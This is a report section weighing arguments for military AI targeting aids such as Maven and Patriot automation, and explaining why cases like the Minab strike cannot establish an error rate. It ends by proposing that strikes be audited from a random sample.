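### The case for using these systems

Commanders who use these systems mostly praise their speed. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, said in March that AI tools had cut tasks from hours or days to seconds (Harding, 2026, *AI at war in Iran*). He added that people always make the final decision about what to strike and when. Defense One (2026) quotes a Washington Post report that AI was helping to gather intelligence, pick targets, plan missions and assess damage faster than was possible before.

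The systems may also save many staff. In *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University reported on the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which had spent years testing Maven in exercises. The corps found that about 20 people using Maven could match the output of a targeting operation that had needed more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The corps made this comparison itself, and it measured the staff's output, not their accuracy. Even if the true saving were a tenth as large, it would free hundreds of people, some of whom could check targets.

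NATO bought its own version of Maven in March 2025 for Allied Command Operations, the headquarters responsible for its military operations. The purchase came six months after the alliance first stated its requirements, and NATO described it as one of the fastest in its history. This shows that experienced commanders wanted the system, but they had not yet seen it tested in a war on the scale of the one in Iran. The best argument for it may be that it gives forces from different countries a shared picture. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado lacked such a picture, and having one could have made their decision faster and more accurate.

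More automation might also make some errors rarer. The Decoder reports that targeting experts want software to compare target lists with public services such as Google Maps and flag any contradiction for a person to review. At Minab, this would have meant using the software to look for reasons not to strike. Lawfare reports that a 2022 Pentagon plan for reducing civilian harm already included instructions to use AI this way, and that the department hired about 166 people to carry out the wider effort. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for such features and so do not get them.

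Speed matters less if the strikes do not help win the war. By July, according to sources O'Connor cites, Cooper was telling Washington that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted, and in November Iran was still attacking American forces. Feldstein argues that leaders have confused the number of targets hit with success. The criticism is fair, but it applies more to the leaders' strategy than to the software, because a decision aid can work well in a campaign that fails.

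### Why these incidents cannot give an error rate

Researchers need to know how many decisions people made with an aid, and how many of those were wrong, to work out how often people make mistakes with it. They also need to know how people would have done without the aid to judge whether it helped. None of the four cases has all this information. Patriot has the best records, but even there the conclusions depend greatly on what researchers count.

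Patriot batteries engaged nine enemy missiles and destroyed two friendly aircraft, so friendly aircraft made up two of 11 engagements, or 18%. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so Patriots shot down only about one aircraft per 20,500 sorties. The first figure is more useful for judging how far to trust a decision to fire, and the second for judging how dangerous it is for a pilot to fly. We can't tell from either figure how many enemy missiles would have hit their targets, or how many friendly aircraft would have been shot down, if the crews had used a less automated system.

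For Maven, even the number of errors is unknown. One known disaster among 13,000 targets does not show that the error rate is low, because strikes that nobody has investigated may also have been wrong. Airwars, which tracks civilian deaths in war, has reviewed hundreds of American assessments of civilian harm and found that they did not examine the technology used to select the target. When Airwars and The Independent asked about a strike on 2 February 2024, a Central Command spokesperson first said there was no indication that AI had been used, then said the command could not determine whether it had. If the military cannot tell which strikes involved AI, it cannot compare them with other strikes.

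Successes are even harder to count, because there may be no incident to report when an aid stops a staff from bombing a school or an officer rejects a bad recommendation. The Chinese ship case became known only because four people talked to journalists. People may have caught many similar errors earlier, or none.

The few comparisons with unaided people address narrower questions. Military Times cites 2024 figures in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time and human analysts 84%. These figures are old for a fast-changing technology, and neither is very relevant to Minab, where the problem was knowing who used a building rather than recognising it. Old target data also caused trouble before Maven. The Decoder reports that some of the data used in Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old. The crew of the USS Vincennes had no modern AI and made a misidentification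 similar to that of the Patriot crews.

Lewis told O'Connor that militaries cannot say whether their AI tools make things better or worse unless they assess the effects of operations involving them. They could start with a random sample of strikes, including those that seemed to go well. For each strike, investigators would record what the machine proposed, what people knew before they saw the proposal, how long they spent, what they checked and what was really there. They would need the same records for recommendations that staff rejected and for similar targets that staff chose without the machine.
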